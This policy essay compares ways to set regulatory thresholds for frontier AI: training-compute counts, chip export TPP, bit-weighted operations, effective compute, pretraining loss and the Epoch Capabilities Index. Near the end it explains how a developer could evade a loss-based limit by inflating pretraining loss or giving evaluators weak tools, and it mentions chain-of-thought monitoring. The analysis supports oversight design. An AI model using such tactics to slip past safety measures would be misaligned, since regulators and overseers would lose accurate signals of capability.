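David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the proposed 10^25 threshold on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that leading models use about 10^27 operations, so the threshold is about a hundred times too low to single them out. He also argued that it would impose costs that smaller firms and independent developers could absorb less easily than well-funded laboratories.

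McCandlish's disclosure came four days later and weakens the first part. The largest runs may well have reached 10^27 operations, but some models that advanced the frontier used fewer than 10^26. A model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations exceeds a threshold of 10^25 by a factor of seven but falls below a threshold of 10^26.

The second part of Sacks's argument would be a strong objection to a rule based on compute alone. A firm can now reach 10^25 operations for a few million dollars, and the cost of writing risk reports and hiring evaluators is no lower for a small firm. Anthropic's revenue and spending conditions remove most of this problem, because a developer below both figures has no duties however large its models are. Sacks does not address those conditions in the argument EconoTimes reports. His objection still has some force for start-ups that raise enough money to spend $1 billion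 a year before they have much revenue, though these are not the small developers he describes.

### How many models each threshold would catch

Without a revenue condition, the number of models matters a great deal. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that number for the end of 2028, with 90% intervals.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | Median |
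|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 103 to 306 | 165 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 45 to 148 | 81 |

In 2025, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered about 15 times as many models as one of 10^26. By the end of 2028, on the median forecast, it would cover only twice as many as the higher threshold. The lower threshold looks much less extreme by then, although a regulator would have to deal with far more models under either one.

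The forecast starts from the total compute available for AI, which Kumar and Manning project to grow 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a bottom-up estimate of chip supply, and 6.3-fold, from past training runs, with the chip-supply rate given three times the weight. They assign 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among runs of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when runs ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total.

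The data come from a list of notable models that omits many smaller ones, so the true number above 10^25 could be higher than the median. The number the EU can regulate could be lower, because the list includes models that developers offer only outside the EU and image or video models that may not count as general-purpose.

The December disclosure casts the most doubt on Kumar and Manning's assumption about the share of compute that goes into final runs. If other developers also use more of their compute for experiments than outsiders thought, fewer models will cross 10^26 than Kumar and Manning predict. The regulator would then have less work, even though the models below the threshold would be no less capable.

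### A threshold that follows the largest run

Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, an option that Erben and colleagues raised for Europe. With that threshold, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

A simplified calculation shows why the number barely changes. Suppose the largest run takes 15% of a year's training compute. Runs within a factor of ten of it take about 90% of the total, and their average size might be 40% of the largest. The number of such runs is

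0.90 / (0.15 × 0.40) = 15

Total compute can grow fourfold a year without changing the number, as long as the largest run keeps the same share of it. If that share fell to 5% because more companies could afford the biggest runs, the number would rise to 45.

The method gives an agency with a fixed staff a stable caseload, but the Claude models show a weakness in it. If one company has trained a model with 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 10^26 and most of the 2026 Claude models fall below it. If the largest run used 3 × 10^26, the threshold is 3 × 10^25 and probably covers many of them. A single large run, even one that produced a mediocre model, would exempt more efficient competitors from their duties.

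The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run. Laboratories normally keep their compute totals secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish says that even Anthropic's limited disclosure has a downside. The European Commission is better placed than most regulators because providers of models above 10^25 must send it their totals. It could use those notifications to set a relative threshold without publishing any company's figure, but it would know little about runs by developers that never enter the European market.

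### Rules without a compute threshold

Some, including the AI researcher Joshua Achiam, would prefer rules with no compute threshold. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader safety bill, and asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on an evaluation of a system's actual risks. The Claude disclosure strengthens the case for evaluation, because a developer with better methods can now build a leading model below 10^26.

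The best reply is that someone first has to decide which models to evaluate. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) defends compute as the kind of first filter that Heim and Koessler described. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would cost more than many start-ups could afford, and would mean thousands of evaluations of models that plainly pose no such risk. Other filters, such as the number of users or the harm a model has caused, can be measured only after release.

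Part of that defence is now out of date. It assumed that the most advanced language models were consistently the ones trained with the most compute, so a slowly rising threshold would keep covering them. Transformer anticipated this problem and suggested either counting reinforcement learning compute or covering any model as capable as those at the threshold. California already counts reinforcement learning. Versions of SB 1047 included a capability criterion, which would cover an efficient model below 10^26, but a developer has to test the model to find out whether it qualifies.

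That burden is acceptable for a company with billions in revenue, which tests its models anyway. A rule could therefore use revenue and research spending to exempt small developers, and require every covered company to evaluate all its new models, whatever their training compute. This rule would miss a dangerous model from a small company, but a compute threshold would catch it if the training run was large enough. That is a good reason to keep a compute threshold alongside the financial criteria, as SB 53 does by imposing basic duties on frontier developers of any size.

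California may go further. On 18 November its government published recommendations for new legislation. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced them, calls for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Taken literally, the proposal would also subject small firms to testing and impose the costs that defenders of compute thresholds wanted to spare them.

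## US chip export controls: weighting operations by their bits

US export controls on AI chips rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The European, Californian and New York laws instead count a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If a law on models weighted training compute by bits too, a developer could lower a model's count by switching to a shorter number format.

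### How to score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. It rewrote the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The technical notes to the chip controls give the formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step, D = A × B + C, contains one multiplication and one addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed manufacturers print on data sheets. A chip reaches the main threshold, a TPP of 4,800, at 300 trillion operations per second with 16-bit arithmetic or 600 trillion with 8-bit.

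The bit length is "the largest bit-length of the inputs to the multiply operation", so multiplying a 4-bit parameter by an 8-bit signal counts as an 8-bit operation. The precision of the running sum C does not matter. If a chip scores differently in different formats, "the highest 'TPP' value should be used". For chips that can skip zeros, the score uses the speed for "dense matrices (e.g., without sparsity)", so the doubled speeds on Nvidia's data sheets do not count.

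Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying each speed by its bit length gives scores of 989 × 16 = 15,824 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which differ only because of rounding. Mistakenly using the sparse 8-bit speed would give 31,664.

The two scores match because the H100 runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. The B200 follows the same pattern down to 4 bits, but the GB300's 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed. The GB300 figures in the table start from a 16-bit speed of 2,500 trillion operations per second for each chip. Nvidia's ratios then give 5,000 trillion at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4.

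| Chip | Score at 16 bits | Score at 8 bits | Score at 4 bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | no 4-bit arithmetic | 15,832 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The GB300's TPP is 50% higher than its 8-bit score. For a developer that trains in BF16, one GB300 does the work of 2.5 H100s but has the TPP of 3.8. In 4-bit arithmetic, its speed advantage over the H100 is larger than the ratio of their TPPs. Nvidia measured matrix multiplication on this generation at seven times the H100's speed, which is about twice the TPP ratio and close to the 7.6-fold difference between the GB300's 4-bit peak and the H100's 8-bit peak.

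Halving the bit length of a chip's operations need not exactly double its speed. A researcher quoted in IBM Research's *How low-precision computing boosts efficiency* points out that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² work. On that basis, halving the digits would allow four times as many multiplications with the same circuitry. But the amount of data to move only halves, which limits the gain. The GB300's speed triples from 8 to 4 bits, which is between a twofold and a fourfold gain.

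### Why the weighting suits chips

When an exporter ships a chip, nobody knows which format the buyer will use, so the chip's TPP is the highest score it gets in any format. If operations weren't weighted by their bits, the B200's score in its fastest format would be four times its 16-bit score. The weighting makes its score the same in all three formats.

The right weighting for short numbers depends on what the regulator is trying to detect. In 2006 the US government replaced an earlier measure of computer performance with one based on 64-bit arithmetic, partly to remove "the inflation introduced by short word length operands", according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The government wanted to identify vector supercomputers, which had particular military value, and 64-bit speed set them apart best. AI training works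 well with short numbers, so a measure that ignored them would miss much of what makes an AI chip useful.

The US government kept the TPP formula in 2026 and found new uses for it. In January it added the same definition to the tariff schedule, with a 25% duty on imported AI chips that fall within set ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has faster memory, and only the H200 falls within the ranges. Under regulations current in August, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, applicants for export licences had to add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment.

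In November the Bureau also restricted remote access to chips, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. A law firm's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), puts the limit at a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. None of the main changes it lists affects how exporters calculate TPP.

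About 758 H100s or 200 GB300s have a combined TPP of 12 million. The time such a cluster would take to perform 10^25 operations depends on the chip and the number format. The figures in the table are based on 40% utilisation and the same format throughout.

| Cluster at the limit | Precision | Days to perform 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | BF16 | 386 |
| 758 H100s | FP8 | 193 |
| 200 GB300 chips | BF16 | 579 |
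| 200 GB300 chips | FP8 | 289 |
| 200 GB300 chips | FP4 | 96 |

So a limit on TPP does not correspond to a fixed amount of training compute. The fastest of these clusters would reach the European threshold in about three months, and the slowest in 19 months. This variation is tolerable for an export rule because the Bureau wants to limit both training and running advanced models, and because the cluster's owner can change the number format at any time.

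### The same weighting applied to a training run

A bit-weighted count would multiply each training operation by its bit length and add up the results. One 16-bit multiplication would count as 16 bit-operations. To keep the European threshold of 10^25 operations equivalent for a model trained in BF16, lawmakers would have to set it at 1.6 × 10^26 bit-operations.

Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter test model took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train. Each of the first three rows below shows the weighted total if every operation used a single format. The fourth row follows Nvidia's 4-bit recipe, which kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16. The fifth is for the version that switched to BF16 for the last 1.8 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens.

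| Precision of the run | Average bits | Bit-operations | Equivalent 16-bit operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| 8 bits | 8 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 bits | 4 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Nvidia's 4-bit recipe | 5.9 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| The same, finishing in BF16 | 7.7 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^23 |

The 16-bit run would count four times as much as one that used 4 bits throughout. In the real recipe the ratio is 2.7, because the few layers in BF16 account for 43% of the bit-operations.

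Nvidia's 8-bit and 4-bit models got similar benchmark scores, although the 8-bit model's bit-weighted operation count would be 35% higher. The mismatch is larger between 16 and 8 bits. When DeepSeek compared the two while developing V3, the loss in FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16, but switching from BF16 to FP8 would halve the bit-weighted count.

Whether the weighting is fair depends on how much a shorter operation contributes to the model. The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted predicts that a model like Nvidia's would have a loss roughly 0.25% higher if it had 9% fewer parameters and was trained on the same text. This suggests that an 8-bit operation contributes at least 0.91 times as much as a 16-bit one, while the weighting counts it as 0.5.

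Weighting operations by their bits works much better from 8 to 4 bits. Castro and colleagues' 4-bit method needs 1.66 times as many operations as FP8 training to reach the same loss, so each 4-bit operation is worth 0.60 of an 8-bit one. If two models of equal quality were trained, one in FP8 and the other with this method, the second model's weighted count would be 17% lower than the first's. Under the present laws, its count would be 66% higher. On this evidence, a bit-weighted count treats the two models more equally than the existing count.

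From 16 to 4 bits, though, weighting operations by their bits discounts them too steeply. In Nvidia's test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit version had a loss about 1.5% higher than the BF16 version. By the same rough conversion, a 4-bit operation is worth about 0.62 of a 16-bit one, compared with a weight of 0.25, or 0.37 if the run mixed formats as the larger one did.

### What it would do to a threshold

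With the threshold at 1.6 × 10^26 bit-operations, a developer could perform 10^25 operations in BF16, 2 × 10^25 in FP8 or 2.7 × 10^25 with Nvidia's 4-bit recipe before reaching it. The hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters took 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It would exceed the threshold if trained in BF16 and fall 40% below it if trained in FP8, though its capabilities would hardly differ. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining, now 3% below the European threshold, would fall to about half the bit-operation threshold.

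A weighted count would thus reward developers for using shorter formats, which most large developers have other reasons to use. The threshold would in effect rise as the industry adopted them, without any decision by lawmakers.

A practical advantage of weighting is that an inspector would not need to know the format on some chips. In the earlier example of 770,000 B200 chip-hours, the BF16 run and the FP4 run both come to 4 × 10^25 bit-operations. This does not hold on the GB300, where the same number of chip-hours yields 50% more bit-operations in FP4 than in the other formats.

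Lawmakers could also weight operations by their value to the model instead of their bit length. Keep the Future Human, an essay in favour of limits on AI computation, proposes 16-bit operations as the standard and says that "appropriate conversion factors should be established" for other formats. A factor of about 0.9 for FP8 would fit DeepSeek's result, but a factor so close to 1 would hardly be worth adding. No single factor works for 4-bit operations, because their value depends on the training method. The best earlier method that Castro and colleagues tested needed about 13 times as many operations as FP8 training, while their own needed 1.66 times as many. Better rounding thus raised the value of an operation about eightfold on the same type of chip, so a factor written into law in 2024 would have been badly wrong a year later.

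TPP is therefore a poor template for a training-compute threshold. It measures what a chip could do in whichever format suits the buyer, whereas a finished training run has already used a particular format, and that choice has only a modest effect on the model. Counting every operation once overstates some 4-bit runs and so brings a few weaker models under the rules, but weighting operations by their bits tends to leave out capable ones.

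### How the AI Diffusion rule counted a model's operations

The Bureau used both kinds of count in one regulation, the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule would have required licences to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), another law firm's summary, gives the chip quota for most countries as a combined TPP of 790 million for 2025 to 2027 (about 50,000 H100s). The rule would also have required licences to export the parameters of some closed models. It covered those trained with 10^26 operations or more, because the Bureau considered training compute "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model".

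For models, the Bureau did not weight operations by their bits. The technical notes in the Federal Register (2025) define these operations as the "mathematical operations" of pretraining and later training, which would include integer arithmetic. Exporters were to count them "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". The notes include an example calculation for a model with a single dense layer, which gives the usual 6ND and does not use the number format.

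The rule did not count collecting and curating data, but it was stricter than the European one about distillation when more than 10% of the operations involved training on unpublished data from a single model. The exporter then had to add the operations that generated the data and, if that model's parameters were also unpublished, its training compute. If several unpublished models had supplied the data, the exporter counted only the training compute of the model trained with the most.

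Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^24 operations training a small model, partly on private text from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. If 9% of the small model's operations involve that text, its total is 3 × 10^24. If 11% do, the share passes the 10% line and the closed model's operations are added, so the total is just over 2 × 10^26 and the small model needs an export licence. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would have been far below that line, since their fine-tuning for reasoning made up less than 1% of their training.

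The rule exempted models with published parameters. It also exempted models that others built from them, unless the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the original's training compute. Closed models were exempt if they used less compute than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. The threshold could therefore rise above 10^26 as open models improved. To give exporters certainty, the Bureau specified that better training methods should not lower it again.

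No exporter ever had to apply these provisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 regulation formally removed the controls on model parameters. US export law no longer has a threshold for models, though the Bureau kept TPP as its measure for chips.

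## Effective compute and pretraining loss as replacement measures

A bit-weighted count adjusts for one technique at a time. Effective compute and pretraining loss are broader measures, meant to capture what a training run achieved. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Pretraining loss measures how well the pretrained model predicts text, without counting operations. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based on loss. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic explained why he thought they would not work.

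### Converting better methods into operations

Researchers express the value of a better training method as a compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C_old / C_new

The gain from a new method is C_old / C_new, where C_new is the number of operations the new method takes to reach some level of performance and C_old is the number the old method would take to match it. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by this gain.

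Gopher and Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues compared, illustrate effective compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using 5.0 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The loss formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla. Matching that loss at Gopher's ratio of about one token per parameter would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Chinchilla's effective compute is therefore 1.2 × 10^24 Gopher-style operations, a gain of 2.0 from its training method.

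The same calculation captures the effects of number formats and sparsity, which a raw operation count does not. The 4-bit method of Castro and colleagues needs 1.66 times as many operations as FP8 training, so its gain relative to FP8 is 0.60. The formula of Tian and colleagues gives a design like DeepSeek-V3's a gain of 6.7 over a dense model at 10^22 operations.

A gain is measured against a particular older method on a particular test. Epoch AI's estimates of the gain from reasoning training, for example, ranged from 1 to 100 depending on the test and the models. A law based on effective compute would have to specify both the older method and the test.

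### How quickly methods improve

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the best-known historical estimate. Using published results for language models from 2012 to 2023, it found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

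Suppose a law uses 2023 methods as its baseline, and a developer performs 10^25 operations three years later with methods that are average for the time. The central estimate of the halving time gives a 23-fold gain, so the effective compute is 2.3 × 10^26. With a halving time of 14 months it is 5.9 × 10^25, and with five months it is 1.5 × 10^27. The same run could therefore be below a threshold of 10^26 or at 15 times that threshold.

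At the central rate, an effective-compute threshold of 10^25 would correspond to 4.4 × 10^23 actual operations after three years. Such a run costs well under $1 million at the rental prices used earlier, so the law would cover many small developers. It would at least exclude the outdated models that worried Erben and colleagues, because a 2023 model's effective compute would still be calculated with the 2023 gain.

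Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the improvement to particular inventions. The trend that Ho and colleagues found implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed key inventions one at a time from small models, they could account for a gain of less than 10-fold. Other improvements described in the literature added less than another factor of 10, which left more than 99% of the total unexplained.

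Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The researchers trained transformers, the design nearly all language models now use, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, at several sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolated to the largest training runs of the period, their results account for a 6,930-fold gain, mainly from the switch to transformers. Progress for small models was much slower than the historical average suggests.

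A single conversion factor works only if a new method saves the same proportion of operations at every scale. For DeepSeek-V3's design, the formula of Tian and colleagues gives a gain of 4.3 at 10^20 operations and 13 at 10^25, although the higher figure is far outside the range of their experiments. A regulator who measured the gain at 10^20 operations would put the effective compute of a 10^25 run at 4.3 × 10^25, whereas using the gain at 10^25 would give 1.3 × 10^26.

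Companies face a similar choice when they measure their own progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. If the company instead tries its 2026 methods on a run of 10^25 operations, its 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so the gain is 2.5-fold. Both figures are correct, but only the company has the data to calculate either. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold efficiency gains each year rest on the first method.

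### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic used effective compute in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it adopted in 2023 for testing and securing its models. It committed to testing for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute grew fourfold, even during a training run. It also committed to testing every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. By the loss formula used above, a fourfold increase in effective compute removes about 22% of the avoidable error.

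When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that the model had not reached the fourfold threshold relative to Claude 3 Opus. Yet Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in Anthropic's own test of autonomous programming, compared with 38% for Opus. A large gain in a skill relevant to the risks the policy addressed therefore occurred below the threshold. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss figures fell from 0.295 for Opus to 0.279 for Sonnet.

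The second version of the policy, from October 2024, kept the factor of four but tied it to automated tests in risky subjects. It also required a new assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Under the third version, from February 2026, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so nobody needs to estimate a gain to know when the next report is due.

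### Pachocki's common limits

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate pretraining loss. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over every token in a large text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI calls the loss "log-perplexity".

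In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki regards better prediction of text as the main source of AI progress and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. He wants developers to use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. As summarised in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), he argues that ordinary benchmarks soon become too easy, whereas perplexity has remained the same measure for years and has reliably signalled new abilities. When OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began to appear one after another in a single company chat thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027.

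Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and on a concrete advance in understanding or monitoring AI behaviour that must come before anyone crosses it. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The developers would then agree on the next limit. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the full passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The passage gives no number for the limits, but it includes a prediction of "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

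Developers would have to stop at these limits, unlike at a legal threshold, but the same measurement could also trigger duties. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, who thought the measurement much better than compute for pacing because much of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

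Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses, including that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach on OpenAI's text. The company's strongest internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November, 0.029 lower than its best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra. That difference is 11% of Astra's avoidable loss if the floor is 0.50, and 48% if the floor is 0.70.

Loss is also a weak measure of performance on particular tasks. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proves that a model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate. Suppose two models each choose between two options ten times. One gives the right option a probability of 55% nine times and 45% once, so it gets nine answers right with a loss of 0.62. The other gives the right option a probability of 95% eight times and 40% twice. It gets eight right, but its loss is lower,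 at 0.22, because it is more confident when it is correct.

### A faster fall since February 2026

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own source code that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. thezvi notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

METR fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If loss kept falling at the new rate from the internal model's 0.732, it would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half.

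The size of the acceleration is uncertain. OpenAI says it has only a small amount of held-out text. According to thezvi, Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it. One possible cause of the acceleration is that developers now train models on more code, which would lower the loss on code faster than the loss on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found evidence against this explanation, because losses on code, web pages and other text correlated strongly in 19 open-weight models. Those models come from other companies, so the result may not hold for OpenAI's.

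Anthropic's figures are better evidence that the acceleration is real, because they come from a different company and different text. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225 (the latter for a model that is still unreleased), about 0.043 a year. So Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but by a factor of about 2.4. This comparison uses only the end points of each period, and METR's method could give a different ratio.

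Neither company's chart shows training compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against operations, which would let readers separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. Without compute figures, nobody outside the companies can convert these losses into effective compute.

### Comparing losses across tokenizers

Anthropic's losses of around 0.2 to 0.3 can't be compared directly with OpenAI's of around 0.7 to 1.0, because each company uses its own text, units and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Claude models would reach a fixed limit on loss per token earlier than equally good OpenAI models.

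The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text:

loss per character = loss per token × tokens / characters

Suppose two models read the same passage of 1,000 characters. One splits it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, and the other into 350 tokens with an average loss of 0.56. Their total losses are 190 and 196, or 0.190 and 0.196 per character. The second model therefore has a much lower loss per token but a slightly higher loss per character. In reply to Davidmanheim's objection, OpenAI staff said that adjusting for such differences in tokenization is easy and that the company had not yet proposed a specific rule.

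The adjustment could also matter when comparing OpenAI's models over time. thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If it doesn't, and the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens than the old one, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 per old token. The 0.045 difference equals two years of progress at the pre-2026 rate, so METR's first line would be too flat and the later acceleration would look too large.

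Normalising loss by text length solves the tokenizer problem only if every model is tested on the same text. Suitable text is hard to find because developers may already have trained on anything public, and OpenAI is unlikely to share its private code with rivals. Ivanov used text written after the models' training data ended, which is a reasonable solution for open-weight models. For closed models, an outside assessor would have to bring fresh text to each company and run the model on it before post-training.

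### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative to loss measures the finished model. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. It treats a benchmark as a test with a difficulty D and a steepness α, and a model as a candidate with a capability C. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together by finding the values that best predict the real scores. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50% and one at 150 should score 73%. Researchers can compare two models that took different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. They can also add harder benchmarks when the old ones become too easy.

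Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Distances between scores depend on the shape of the formula, so ten points at the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as ten points at the bottom. The index also averages over subjects, so a model with an average score could be unusually good at one dangerous task.

The index reflects everything that affects test results, including reinforcement learning, distillation and long answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train and scores 139.6. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, on about 15 trillion tokens, but scores 127.7. Of the two, only Llama is above the European threshold, despite its lower score.

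Loss and the index also accelerated at different times. The best index score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when, Epoch AI notes, reasoning models were arriving and laboratories were turning to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat during that period. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but it found no acceleration of similar size in the index, according to 机器之心.

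### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" and says developers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. His first objection to using loss as a limit is that it ignores reinforcement learning. He illustrates this with OpenAI's data and Anthropic's internal version of the index. The last column gives Epoch AI's own scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index, Anthropic's version | Index, Epoch AI |
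|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

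Ivanov estimated how much models improve without any change in loss. He fitted a linear regression to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting their index scores from the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap on loss.

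Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result holds for closed models. He is unsure that it does, especially if a cap led developers to put more effort into post-training. A threshold that only triggers duties would have a related problem, because the capability that a given loss represents changes over time, much as it does for a given number of operations. After two years, a model just short of a fixed loss threshold would score about 14 points higher than its predecessors at the same loss, which is the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

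Kaplan's second objection, as 机器之心 explains it, is that developers could raise the raw model's loss with almost no harm to their business, since customers don't buy low pretraining loss. A developer could change how the parameter updates shrink at the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or use a method that doesn't predict tokens one by one. It could also present the test text in an unfamiliar format. If the format raised the loss by 2 on one token in fifty, the average would rise by 0.04, for example from 0.68 to 0.72.

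Intent is hard to prove in such cases because each choice could have an innocent explanation. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that gave the letter Z no probability would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, however capable it was. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy, but thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most plausible measures. Kaplan thinks the index is more robust because a developer that wanted a lower score would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could detect the lie. However, a developer could give testers small reasoning budgets or poor tools and offer customers better ones.

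Heim and Koessler's argument that compute is hard to game therefore does not carry over to loss. A developer can raise the loss just by making the base model look worse before post-training.

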